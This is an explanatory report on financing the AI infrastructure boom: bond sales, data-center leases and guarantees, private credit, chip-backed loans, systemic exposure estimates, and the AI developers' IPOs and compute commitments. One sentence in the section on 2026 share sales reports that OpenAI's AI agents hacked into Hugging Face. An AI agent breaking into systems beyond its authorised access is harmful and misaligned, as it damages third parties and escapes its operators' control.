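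Forecasters underestimated the increase. In March, Bank of America raised its forecast for 2026 from $140 billion to $175 billion. In July, Goldman Sachs expected about $250 billion, and the companies passed that too. Goldman forecasts $400 billion for 2027.

The table lists the largest bond sales since borrowing rose sharply in September 2025. CoinGape's *Meta Launches First Ever Euro Denominated Bond Offering* (2026) gives the sizes of Microsoft's sale and Meta's April sale.

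| Date | Borrower | Amount | Currencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Oracle | $18 billion | Dollars |
| October 2025 | Meta | $30 billion | Dollars |
| November 2025 | Alphabet | $17.5 billion | Dollars |
| November 2025 | Amazon | $15 billion | Dollars |
| February 2026 | Oracle | $25 billion | Dollars |
| February 2026 | Alphabet | about $32 billion | Dollars, sterling, Swiss francs |
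| March 2026 | Amazon | about $54 billion | Dollars, euros |
| April 2026 | Meta | $25 billion | Dollars |
| July 2026 | Amazon | $25 billion | Dollars |
| August 2026 | Alphabet | $25 billion | Dollars |
| October 2026 | Microsoft | $25 billion | Dollars |
| November 2026 | Oracle | $10 billion | Dollars |
| November 2026 | Meta | $15 billion and €9 billion | Dollars, euros |

The four sales of late 2025 made up two-thirds of the total Bank of America counted for that year. Meta's was the largest, at $30 billion, and the company had to offer yields well above those on its older bonds. According to Mint, some of the new bonds soon yielded about as much as IBM's, even though Meta had a higher credit rating.

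Oracle's $18 billion in bonds was a heavier burden because it had less cash coming in and a much lower credit rating. In November 2025, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights thought Oracle might issue around $65 billion more over three years. Oracle issued at least $35 billion in the next twelve months.

Before Alphabet, the last technology company to sell a 100-year bond was Motorola in 1997, when it was a leading maker of mobile phones. Motorola split in two in 2011, and Google bought the phone business the next year. Investors who buy a 100-year bond are therefore relying on the company to survive changes that nobody can foresee, whether from AI or from other causes.

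Borrowers have also turned to smaller markets. Amazon sold bonds in Swiss francs in May and in Canadian dollars in June (Smith, Gambale and Barbuscia, 2026, *Amazon's new bonds sale draws muted demand as AI debt floods market*). It then raised £4.25 billion in its first sterling sale, according to KSL's *Amazon will raise $5.8 billion in first sterling bond sale*. Alphabet sold A$5.5 billion of bonds in August and €6 billion in November. It then offered bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, according to Reuters' *Alphabet’s debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about US$5b*. More than half of the early Hong Kong orders came from the banks arranging the sale, so their total overstates outside demand.

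Selling bonds in foreign currencies reaches investors who buy few dollar bonds, and interest rates in some of these currencies are lower. Converting the money into dollars offsets part of the saving, because the company then has to pay to hedge against exchange-rate changes or bear the risk itself. But Alphabet and Meta can pay interest from the advertising revenue they earn in euros, and the debt offsets some of the currency risk on their foreign assets, an advantage that Reuters' *Meta sells first bonds in euros, raises €9 billion* (2026) also mentions.

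### Who buys the bonds

Insurers and pension funds buy corporate bonds because they want long-dated debt, while bond index funds buy them to track an index. Most bond indexes weight each borrower by its outstanding debt, so a company that doubles its debt roughly doubles its weight. The funds then have to hold more of its bonds, whatever their managers think of its plans.

Managers who do choose their bonds gave reasons for buying Amazon's that had little to do with AI. Robert Tipp of PGIM Fixed Income told Transport Topics that the quality of government debt was in long-term decline and that companies had a clearer interest in protecting their credit. Such a buyer is comparing Amazon's bonds with Treasury bonds rather than with AI shares. Richard Cheng of the asset manager Nuveen liked Amazon's varied sources of revenue and its lack of a dividend. Cash that a company pays to shareholders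 is no longer available to repay lenders.

### Why lenders and shareholders judge the spending differently

Suppose a company owes its lenders $106 next year and can choose between two plans. Under a cautious plan it will certainly be worth $200. Under an ambitious AI plan it has an equal chance of being worth $400 or $60.

The ambitious plan is worth $230 on average, more than the cautious plan. Shareholders receive $94 under the cautious plan, and either $294 or nothing under the ambitious one, an average of $147. Lenders receive their full $106 under the cautious plan, and either $106 or $60 under the ambitious one, an average of $83. Lenders lose from a decision that raises the company's average value because they bear part of the loss if the plan fails and receive none of the extra gain if it succeeds.

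The example exaggerates the danger for lenders to the richest hyperscalers. In March, Amazon would have had to lose almost all its value before it was worth less than its bonds, although its long leases add to what it owes. But lenders can lose money well before a default. In November, Meta paid a spread of 220 basis points on a 30-year bond, 90 more than on a similar bond in April, according to CoinGape. A 90-basis-point rise in yield lowers the price of a 30-year bond that pays 6.6% interest by almost 11%, so an investor who had to sell would lose more than a year and a half of interest.

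Lenders charge more to companies that depend more on borrowing. The Business Times' *Apple raises US$7.5 billion from investment-grade debt offering* (2026) compares the spreads on ten-year bonds that four companies had recently sold. Apple, which has mostly stayed out of the AI buildout, paid 55 basis points, and Microsoft, which still has free cash flow, paid 65. Meta paid 160 and Oracle paid 310.

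Selling new shares also affects shareholders and bondholders in opposite ways. S&P rates Oracle BBB−, the lowest investment grade, according to *Oracle-Anleihen und Alphabet-Anleihe* (2026). One more cut could force some pension funds and insurers to sell their Oracle bonds. On November 2, Oracle was borrowing $10 billion at interest rates of 7% to 8.65%. Its shares fell almost 9% that day, partly because it also planned to sell $10 billion of new stock. The sale would give existing shareholders a smaller part of whatever Oracle earns from AI, but it would make Oracle's bonds safer by raising another $10 billion that the company never has to repay.

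## Leases, special-purpose companies, private credit and loans against chips

A technology company can also rent a data center from another company, which borrows the money, builds the site and owns it. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, links the spread of these deals to the hyperscalers' cash flow, which falls short of their capital expenditure for the first time in 2026.

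### How a separate company borrows and builds

The borrower is usually a special-purpose company, a legal entity set up to own a single project. Investors put in some equity, and the technology company often takes a minority stake. The special-purpose company borrows the rest from private credit funds and other institutions and pays for construction. The technology company signs a lease that starts when the site is ready, and sometimes adds a guarantee. The rent then pays the interest and gradually repays the loan. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes this structure and calls the result "shadow borrowing".

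Loans to such projects are often non-recourse. If the rent stops, the lenders can take the data center, but they generally cannot claim the sponsor's other property unless the contract includes a guarantee (Market Business News, *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*). The special-purpose company has no other business to repay them from, so lenders care most about who signed the lease and for how long.

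The length of the lease also affects the tenant's accounts. Under US accounting rules, a company records no liability for a lease until the lease begins. It then records the discounted rent for the period it is reasonably certain to stay. With rent of $3 billion a year and a 6% discount rate, a 16-year lease adds about $30 billion to the tenant's liabilities, while a four-year lease adds about $10 billion, even if the tenant has an option to stay for the other 12 years.

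A tenant with a short lease thus reports less debt and can leave sooner, but four years of rent will not repay a loan on a building meant to last for decades. One way to persuade lenders to lend anyway is a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover part of the shortfall if the building is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture to own Hyperion, the data center campus in Louisiana. Meta (2025) put the development cost at about $27 billion. The Blue Owl funds own 80% and Meta 20%, and each side must fund its share of the cost, about $21.6 billion for Blue Owl and $5.4 billion for Meta. Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling debt privately to PIMCO and other investors. Meta did not disclose in the announcement how much of the money was debt.

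Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings. The Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash at the start, and the joint venture passed about $3 billion of it to Meta. Without the venture, Meta would have had to keep paying for the project alone. Meta still manages the construction and the property.

The joint venture's $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not for chips, which should lose their value sooner. Bisnow reports that the campus will initially have two gigawatts of computing. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing hardware, so two gigawatts would cost $28 billion, which is close to Meta's figure. The hardware would add about $60 billion.

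Meta's leases run for four years from completion, with options to extend. Bisnow notes that leases of this size usually last at least ten years. To make up for the short leases, Meta guaranteed the value of the campus for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease and certain conditions are met, it must pay an amount based on the campus's value at that time, up to a cap.

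*How to Read an AI Headline*, from the research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), puts the cap on Meta's guarantees at $28 billion. Meta has recorded no liability for the Louisiana guarantee because it considers a payment "not probable". That may well be right, since Meta can avoid the payment by staying. But the guarantee makes the four-year lease much less flexible than it looks. Leaving would cost Meta little if other companies want the campus, but could cost it billions of dollars if demand for computing has collapsed and the campus is worth little.

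Much would depend on whether anyone else could use a site of that size in rural Louisiana. Fed governor Michael Barr made a similar point about substations and grid connections in his November speech (quoted in Richter 2026). He said extra power capacity will be useful in some areas whatever happens to AI, but in others it may stand idle for years, like some of the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid in the 1990s.

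### Who bears a $2.5 billion shortfall

Suppose a special-purpose company borrows $9 billion to build a data center. The tenant pays rent for several years and then leaves while the company still owes $6 billion. No new tenant will pay enough to cover the loan, so the lenders force a sale of the building for $3.5 billion, which leaves $2.5 billion unpaid.

| Tenant's guarantee | Tenant pays | Lenders lose | Share of the $6 billion that lenders recover |
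|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $2.5 billion | Nothing | 100% |
| Capped at $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | 83% |
| None | Nothing | $2.5 billion | 58% |

The owners of the special-purpose company lose their equity in all three cases, because the sale raises less than the lenders are owed. Lenders with a full guarantee are in much the same position as holders of the tenant's own bonds, while those without one depend on the building's resale price for repayment.

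A capped guarantee can protect some lenders fully and others only partly. Suppose the $6 billion consists of $4 billion of senior debt, which is repaid first, and $2 billion of junior debt. Without a guarantee, the senior lenders lose $0.5 billion and the junior lenders lose everything. With a guarantee capped at $1.5 billion, there is $5 billion to distribute, so the senior lenders lose nothing and the junior lenders lose half their money. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed found that the riskier slices of data-center debt belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend mainly to smaller firms) and other private lenders.

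The guarantee also depends on Meta's finances, because Meta is both tenant and guarantor at Hyperion. It protects lenders if Meta chooses to leave, but it would be worth much less if Meta left because it was short of money. Meta's advertising profits make that unlikely. The risk is serious when the tenant is an AI developer, so such projects often need a guarantee from a richer company.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

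The largest such guarantee is from Nvidia, which agreed in August 2026 to provide up to $105 billion in total support for nine buildings that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio. In *Who Pays First*, Perera (2026) uses the contracts to work out when Nvidia would have to pay.

Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is complete and ready for service, and Nvidia expects the first to do so in the fiscal year that begins on January 31, 2028. After that, Nvidia would have to pay only if the tenant defaulted and didn't fix the default within the time the lease allows. Nvidia could then check the claim and might choose between remedies. Cape Fear Advisors says the cap declines over 20 years. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by November 17.

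Nvidia's guarantee is narrower than Meta's. It covers a tenant that cannot or does not pay, while Meta's also covers a tenant that chooses to leave. A lender therefore has to read the terms as well as the cap. One clause Perera found lets the landlord sell a building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments, provided the buyer gives up that right in writing before the sale. If the tenant later failed, a bank that had lent to the buyer would have a claim on a building without a paying tenant, and any money from Nvidia would go to the previous owner.

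Lenders to the Ohio project also face a risk that Hyperion's lenders mostly avoid. OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI fell badly short, which would also reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Nvidia is rich enough to withstand a large drop in sales, but it would have to pay on its guarantee while its own income was falling.

### Private credit

Private credit is direct lending by funds and insurers, outside banks and public bond markets. It suits data-center projects because a few lenders can negotiate a loan to fit one lease and its guarantees, and pay out the money as construction proceeds. Life insurers may also be drawn to a project loan that pays more interest than the tenant's own bonds, if the tenant is as likely to pay its rent as to repay those bonds.

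Morgan Stanley estimated that private credit would finance about $700 billion of data-center spending from 2026 to 2028, or over $230 billion a year, according to ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. By late November 2026, the hyperscalers had sold more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), which uses a broader count than LSEG's. Investors can follow bond sales almost daily, but private loans rarely trade, so outsiders have no market price from which to judge whether lenders have become worried.

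The separate legal entities can also make a fund look more diversified than it is. A fund might own the debt of ten special-purpose companies in ten states and still depend on two or three tenants. Economists at the BIS warned in March that such deals were increasing the exposure of insurers and private credit funds to the hyperscalers (Bloomberg Government, *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks*, 2026). A study by Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su mapped the industry's contracts in mid-2026 and found the same overlap, according to Market Business News. It also found that existing projects had substantial equity, which would absorb losses before lenders did. But in its model of further expansion, debt pays for nearly 60% of the new investment, and equity is smaller relative to what companies owe.

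By November, private credit funds had started turning down some AI deals because they were worried about credit quality, according to Bloomberg.

### High-yield notes backed by a signed lease

A developer without an investment-grade rating can borrow by selling high-yield notes secured by the data center and the rent the tenant has agreed to pay. High-yield bond funds are the natural buyers.

The first risk is usually a construction delay. The tenant pays no rent until the building is ready, but the developer owes interest on the notes from the day it sells them. Interest on $3 billion of notes at 8% is $240 million a year. If a transformer or a gas turbine arrives a year late, the developer has to pay that interest without any rent coming in, and the tenant may have the right to cancel the lease.

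Once the building is open, the risk is that the tenant can't pay its rent. An AI developer such as Anthropic has fast-growing revenue but depends on investors, so lenders may want a hyperscaler to agree to cover the rent if the developer can't. Google has done this for Anthropic's data-center leases in Kentucky. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, argues that such a backstop can also secure rights to the computing capacity. If Google has those rights, it would get computing capacity in return for paying Anthropic's rent, so the backstop would cost it less than the face value suggests. Cape Fear Advisors counts $43.8 billion of credit backstops that Alphabet, Google's parent, has given to data-center companies.

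Lenders in these deals can easily mistake the guarantor's strength for the project's. They depend mainly on Google if its backstop covers all the rent for the life of the notes. If the backstop ends earlier or covers only part of the rent, they depend on Anthropic or the next tenant for the rest.

### Securities backed by rents and mortgages

Once a data center is finished, its owner can borrow against it more cheaply because construction can no longer go wrong. A bank may pool the rents from several buildings and sell bonds repaid from those rents, called asset-backed securities, or pool mortgages on the buildings and sell commercial mortgage-backed securities. Insurers, pension funds and bond funds buy both kinds. climateerinvest (2025) puts the total of these bonds for data centers at about $49 billion in October 2025, which is small compared with the private loans Morgan Stanley expects.

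These bonds usually come in slices, like the senior and junior debt in the earlier example. If one tenant leaves, the junior slice loses income first and the senior slice may lose nothing. The risk grows if many leases end at about the same time, or if the owner has to refinance after interest rates have risen. An old building may also need expensive new cooling and power equipment before it can house the latest racks. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a traditional rack used 5 to 10 kilowatts, while current AI racks can use well over 100. Past rent is therefore a poor guide to what a building designed for the older racks will earn under its next lease.

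### Loans secured on chips

Computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center, which gives borrowers a reason to use it as collateral. The neoclouds CoreWeave, Crusoe, Fluidstack and Lambda have all done so, according to materialtech's *Data centers the canary in the AI hype coalmine*. The lender, usually a private credit fund or a bank, takes a claim on the chips and generally on the payments from customers who rent them. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* reports that CoreWeave owes about $50 billion in total, including ordinary bonds, and that some of those bonds yielded almost 18% in the autumn of 2026.

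Customer contracts tend to fail before the chips do. As long as customers pay, the chips' resale value matters little to the lender. If a large customer cancels, or its contract ends before the loan does, the neocloud has to rent the same chips to someone else at the current price. The lender needs the resale value only if that income is too low to cover the loan payments.

Suppose a lender provides $800 million against $1 billion of new chips, and the borrower repays $160 million of the loan each year for five years. The table compares the remaining debt with the value of the chips. In one case the chips lose value evenly over six years, and in the other they lose 40% of their remaining value each year.

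| End of year | Still owed | Chips' value, even decline over six years | Chips' value, 40% decline each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $640 million | $833 million | $600 million |
| 2 | $480 million | $667 million | $360 million |
| 3 | $320 million | $500 million | $216 million |
| 4 | $160 million | $333 million | $130 million |

The chips are always worth more than the remaining loan under the slower decline, but less from the first year under the faster one. If the borrower failed at the end of the second year under the faster decline, the lender would recover $360 million of the $480 million it was owed. The lender could protect itself by asking for repayment over three years. The borrower would then owe $533 million after one year and $267 million after two, less than the chips would be worth even under the faster decline. But it would have to repay $267 million a year instead of $160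 million, which not every neocloud could afford.

### How long chips keep their value

Barr warned that specialized chips "may depreciate quickly as newer technologies overtake them". Limited electricity makes this more likely, because the owner of a site that can't get more power can increase its output only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, even when the old ones still work. From the start of 2025, Amazon reduced the assumed life of some servers in its accounts from six years to five because it judged that AI had sped up technological change.

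Meta moved the other way at the same time, lengthening the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years. A longer life lowers the yearly depreciation charge and raises reported profit, which gives managers a reason to be optimistic about how long servers will last. But some commercial evidence supports Meta's estimate. Amazon has customers waiting for computing, and hardware prices rose in 2026. While new chips are scarce, customers will pay for old ones, and many tasks do not need the newest hardware. Barr himself allowed that demand might use all the capacity now under construction "and then some" (Asianet Newsable, *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'*).

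For a lender, the evidence for quick depreciation seems more relevant. The high value of old chips in 2026 comes from a shortage, and a lender is most likely to seize chips when the shortage has ended. Neoclouds would then be failing for the same reason that used chips were cheap, and several lenders might be trying to sell at once. A lender with its own investors to repay may not be able to keep the chips until demand recovers, as an owner with no debts could.

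### Guarantees from chip designers

Lenders can pass this risk to chip designers. According to 樊's summary of the Fed's report, designers often guarantee the resale value of chips that serve as collateral. Nvidia or Broadcom can judge better than an insurer how soon the next generation will make current chips obsolete, partly because they decide when to release it. But they also profit from the original sale, so their guarantee is weaker evidence that chips hold their value than one from a company that doesn't sell them.

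Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips, was the larger guarantor until Nvidia's Ohio deal. Cape Fear Advisors puts Broadcom's guarantees at $29 billion in mid-2026, compared with $3.5 billion for Nvidia. In this kind of financing, a special-purpose company typically borrows from private credit funds and other large institutions to buy chips, which an AI developer pays to use. The chips and the developer's payments serve as collateral. If the developer stops paying, the lenders sell or rent out the chips, and the chip designer covers some or all of the shortfall. Junior lenders bear any remaining loss.

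The chip designer may therefore record a sale now and pay part of the price back years later. Only large guarantees matter much to companies of this size, and the amounts have grown quickly. Horowitz reports that Nvidia's latest disclosures list up to $118 billion of guarantees. Chip designers and hyperscalers also own shares in some of the same customers.

Barr said weaker companies are turning to loans against chips and buildings because their other borrowing has become more expensive. Stronger ones use similar deals to protect their credit ratings. Bloomberg's latest example is a $32 billion debt deal that SpaceX arranged in November to get access to chips.

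### Over $3 trillion and just over $4 trillion

The Fed's estimate of off-balance-sheet obligations covers Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg reports that it includes more than $1 trillion of leases that have not begun. Guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay even if it does not use what it ordered, make up more than $2 trillion. The contracts cover energy as well as computing, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026).

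News reports differ on whether the $3 trillion includes ordinary debt. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) includes debt in the total, while Barr treated debt separately. The companies' filings support Barr. Cape Fear Advisors added up the obligations in the seven companies' filings from around June 30 and reached $3.18 trillion without counting any debt.

| Obligation | Amount | Largest example given |
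|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees and backstops for other companies, at their caps | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

Guarantees make up only about 4% of the $3 trillion total, or 7% with Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which came later. Most of the total is rent and purchases that the seven companies intend to pay for anyway. Alphabet's $707 billion includes contracts for content, which may have little to do with data centers.

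The Bank of England estimates hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The Fed's $3 trillion and the $800 billion of debt that Barr expected by the end of the year add up to almost as much, but this is partly a coincidence, because the Bank counts SpaceX and leaves out Nvidia and Broadcom. The Bank is more worried about how the financing connects companies than about its size, and its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

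### Why the totals exceed likely losses

The Fed adds up future payments without discounting them, and notes that its total is "not directly comparable" with debt. Suppose a company has agreed to pay $10 billion a year in rent for 15 years, or $150 billion in total. At an interest rate of 6%, it could cover every payment by setting aside about $97 billion today, so the lease is equivalent to a debt of that size.

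The company also gets a data center in return. If AI disappoints and the company can sublet the site for only 70% of the rent, it loses 30% of each payment. Those losses have a present value of about $29 billion, less than a fifth of the $150 billion in the official count. The company would lose the full discounted rent only if nobody would pay anything for the building.

Guaranteed amounts overstate likely losses by more. A guarantor pays nothing if the tenant stays and pays its rent, and only the shortfall if the tenant defaults. If the tenant in the earlier example had a one-in-ten chance of leaving on the terms described, the guarantee, capped at $1.5 billion, would cost $150 million on average. At Hyperion, the official count adds Meta's rent to its guarantee on the same buildings. Meta could owe both only if it paid its rent and then left after the campus had lost much of its value.

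The average cost of these guarantees is less reassuring when one event could trigger many of them at once. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, tenants would leave several projects in the same year and resale prices would fall together, pushing each shortfall closer to the guarantee's cap. A guarantor with ten such guarantees could owe $15 billion in that year and nothing in the others. The projects' lenders would be exposed to any shortfall above the caps.

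The totals also omit companies that might fail first. The Fed counts only seven large companies, so its total excludes CoreWeave's loans and what OpenAI and Anthropic owe their landlords. At the Ohio campus, it excludes both OpenAI's rent and SB Energy's borrowing. Nvidia signed its $105 billion guarantee there seven weeks after the date of the Fed's chart, and the Fed has not said whether its total includes that guarantee.

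## Share sales, long contracts and supplier investment at the AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, and for most of their history they have spent more than they earned. They cover the difference mainly by selling shares. They also sign contracts to rent computing for years ahead, and their suppliers borrow on the strength of those contracts. Some suppliers also invest in the developers, so a developer may pay its suppliers partly with their own money.

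### Revenue and costs

Anthropic spent far more on computing in 2025 than it earned from customers, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). The table's 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

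| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | −$8.0 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which $2.4 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic could therefore make a large profit for a while if it stopped training new models, but its customers might then leave for a rival with better models.

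Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. It returned to a loss in the third, mostly because demand exceeded the computing capacity it had under contract. It bought $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice, about half of the quarter's computing bill. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* notes that Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that short-term capacity costs significantly more. A developer that signs too few long contracts therefore risks paying these higher prices when demand is strong, while signing too many could leave it paying for capacity it doesn't need.

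Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 is much less informative. About $94 billion of it reflects the rising value of convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the right to receive them, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though Anthropic paid no cash.

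OpenAI had $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its sales grew quickly until the autumn of 2026 and then stopped growing. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that annualized revenue had not changed in two months and that revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections.

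### The share sales of 2026

A developer with fast-growing sales but no steady profit mostly sells shares rather than ordinary bonds, because bond interest is due even if growth stops. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of its listing that he hoped the company would one day be investment grade and able to use debt, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Anthropic's only debt at the end of September was $6.2 billion of convertible notes held by Amazon.

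SpaceX raised a record $75 billion in June in its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The shares first sold for $135, rose above $200, fell to about $108 and were back near $135 by November. SpaceX also trains AI models and rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Tech Jack Solutions estimates that SpaceX's AI division had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and capital expenditure of $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

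Anthropic broke the record on November 18, when it priced its shares at $83. The company sold 956 million shares for about $79.3 billion, and its seven founders sold almost 24 million of their own for about $2 billion. The $81.3 billion usually given for the IPO includes both sales. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, so it received about $105 billion before fees. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.3%, according to Hindustan Times.

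OpenAI had hoped to list in 2026 as well. WGCU reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the listing after the company's agents hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source software platform. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. In preparation, its co-founder Greg Brockman told staff in a memo to put "time-discounted revenue" first (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). The phrase implies that earlier sales count for more than later ones. Until it lists, OpenAI depends on private investors. In its latest round, in November, it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

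### How much Anthropic has agreed to spend

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments rose from $518 billion to over $900 billion in about six weeks. Some of the increase came from new contracts, and some from counting more of the existing ones.

| Total | Date in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | September 29 | Six partners named in a confidential draft of the prospectus |
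| Over $600 billion | October | A later confidential draft |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | October 26 | $417 billion of contracts in the public prospectus, plus an estimate for further capacity |
| About $800 billion | After October 26 | Tom's Hardware's own sum of the deals the prospectus named |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | The company's total in an amended prospectus |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The company's total in a further amendment |

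CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives the September figure, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* gives the figure of over $600 billion, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives the range. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that outsiders had to calculate totals themselves because Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank until November 2.

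Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases through 2045, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to the November 10 filing cited in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price, mainly for Google's chips.

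The total also includes contracts that may never take effect. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the November 2 total was subject to termination rights or to conditions that suppliers had yet to meet, such as obtaining financing, a site or regulatory approval. That left about $680 billion of firmer commitments.

OpenAI has filed confidentially for its listing, so no public prospectus totals its contracts. Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) reports the most recent total, a February target of roughly $600 billion in computing spending through 2030. Altman had earlier spoken of a $1.4 trillion commitment for 30 gigawatts. The newer target averages about $120 billion a year over five years, more than twice OpenAI's current revenue, but OpenAI can abandon it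 more easily than it could a contract.

### What Anthropic owes whatever it uses

The table lists Anthropic's largest contracts. Most of the terms come from Tom's Hardware, and the updated minimum for Google comes from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | When Anthropic can stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion of chip leases | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
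| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft does not deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
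| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure a building in time |

Anthropic must pay Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $437 billion in all, nearly half of its total commitments, however little computing it uses. For example, if it bought only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still have to pay the remaining $30 billion.

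Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is one of the largest in the industry, but it gives SpaceX hardly any assurance of future income. Once the initial periods end, Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, which would cost it little more than $9 billion at the full-delivery rate of about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX can also give 90 days' notice, which would leave Anthropic looking for replacement capacity at short-term prices.

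### Setting the commitments against revenue

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, less than the $81 billion a year that customers were paying it by the end of October. It then has to pay an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030.

Cash from investors can cover part of the increase. Anthropic had about $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the November share sales raised that to about $237 billion. If it spent all of this on the $451.6 billion of commitments it expects to incur by the end of 2030, it would still need about $215 billion from customers, or $50 billion a year. Costs other than computing were about 47% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, revenue of about $95 billion a year, not far above the October pace, would cover the rest of the commitments.

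Anthropic would then start 2031 with no cash and about $449 billion of commitments still to pay. The calculation also ignores agreements without a fixed price and any extra computing bought at short notice. But it suggests that Anthropic can get to 2030 without repeating its extraordinary growth of 2026. Verdict reported that the company had projected $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue by 2028.

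A fall in revenue is the greater danger, because Anthropic has long contracts with its suppliers but not with most of its customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that customers can leave at any time. If revenue fell to $50 billion a year, Anthropic would be about $100 billion short by the end of 2030 on the same assumptions. So far, however, existing customers have increased their spending to about nine times what it was a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

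### How suppliers borrow on a developer's contract

Lenders accepted Anthropic's promises as a basis for large loans to other companies while Anthropic was still small. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies raised for the project: $34.5 billion for Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centers.

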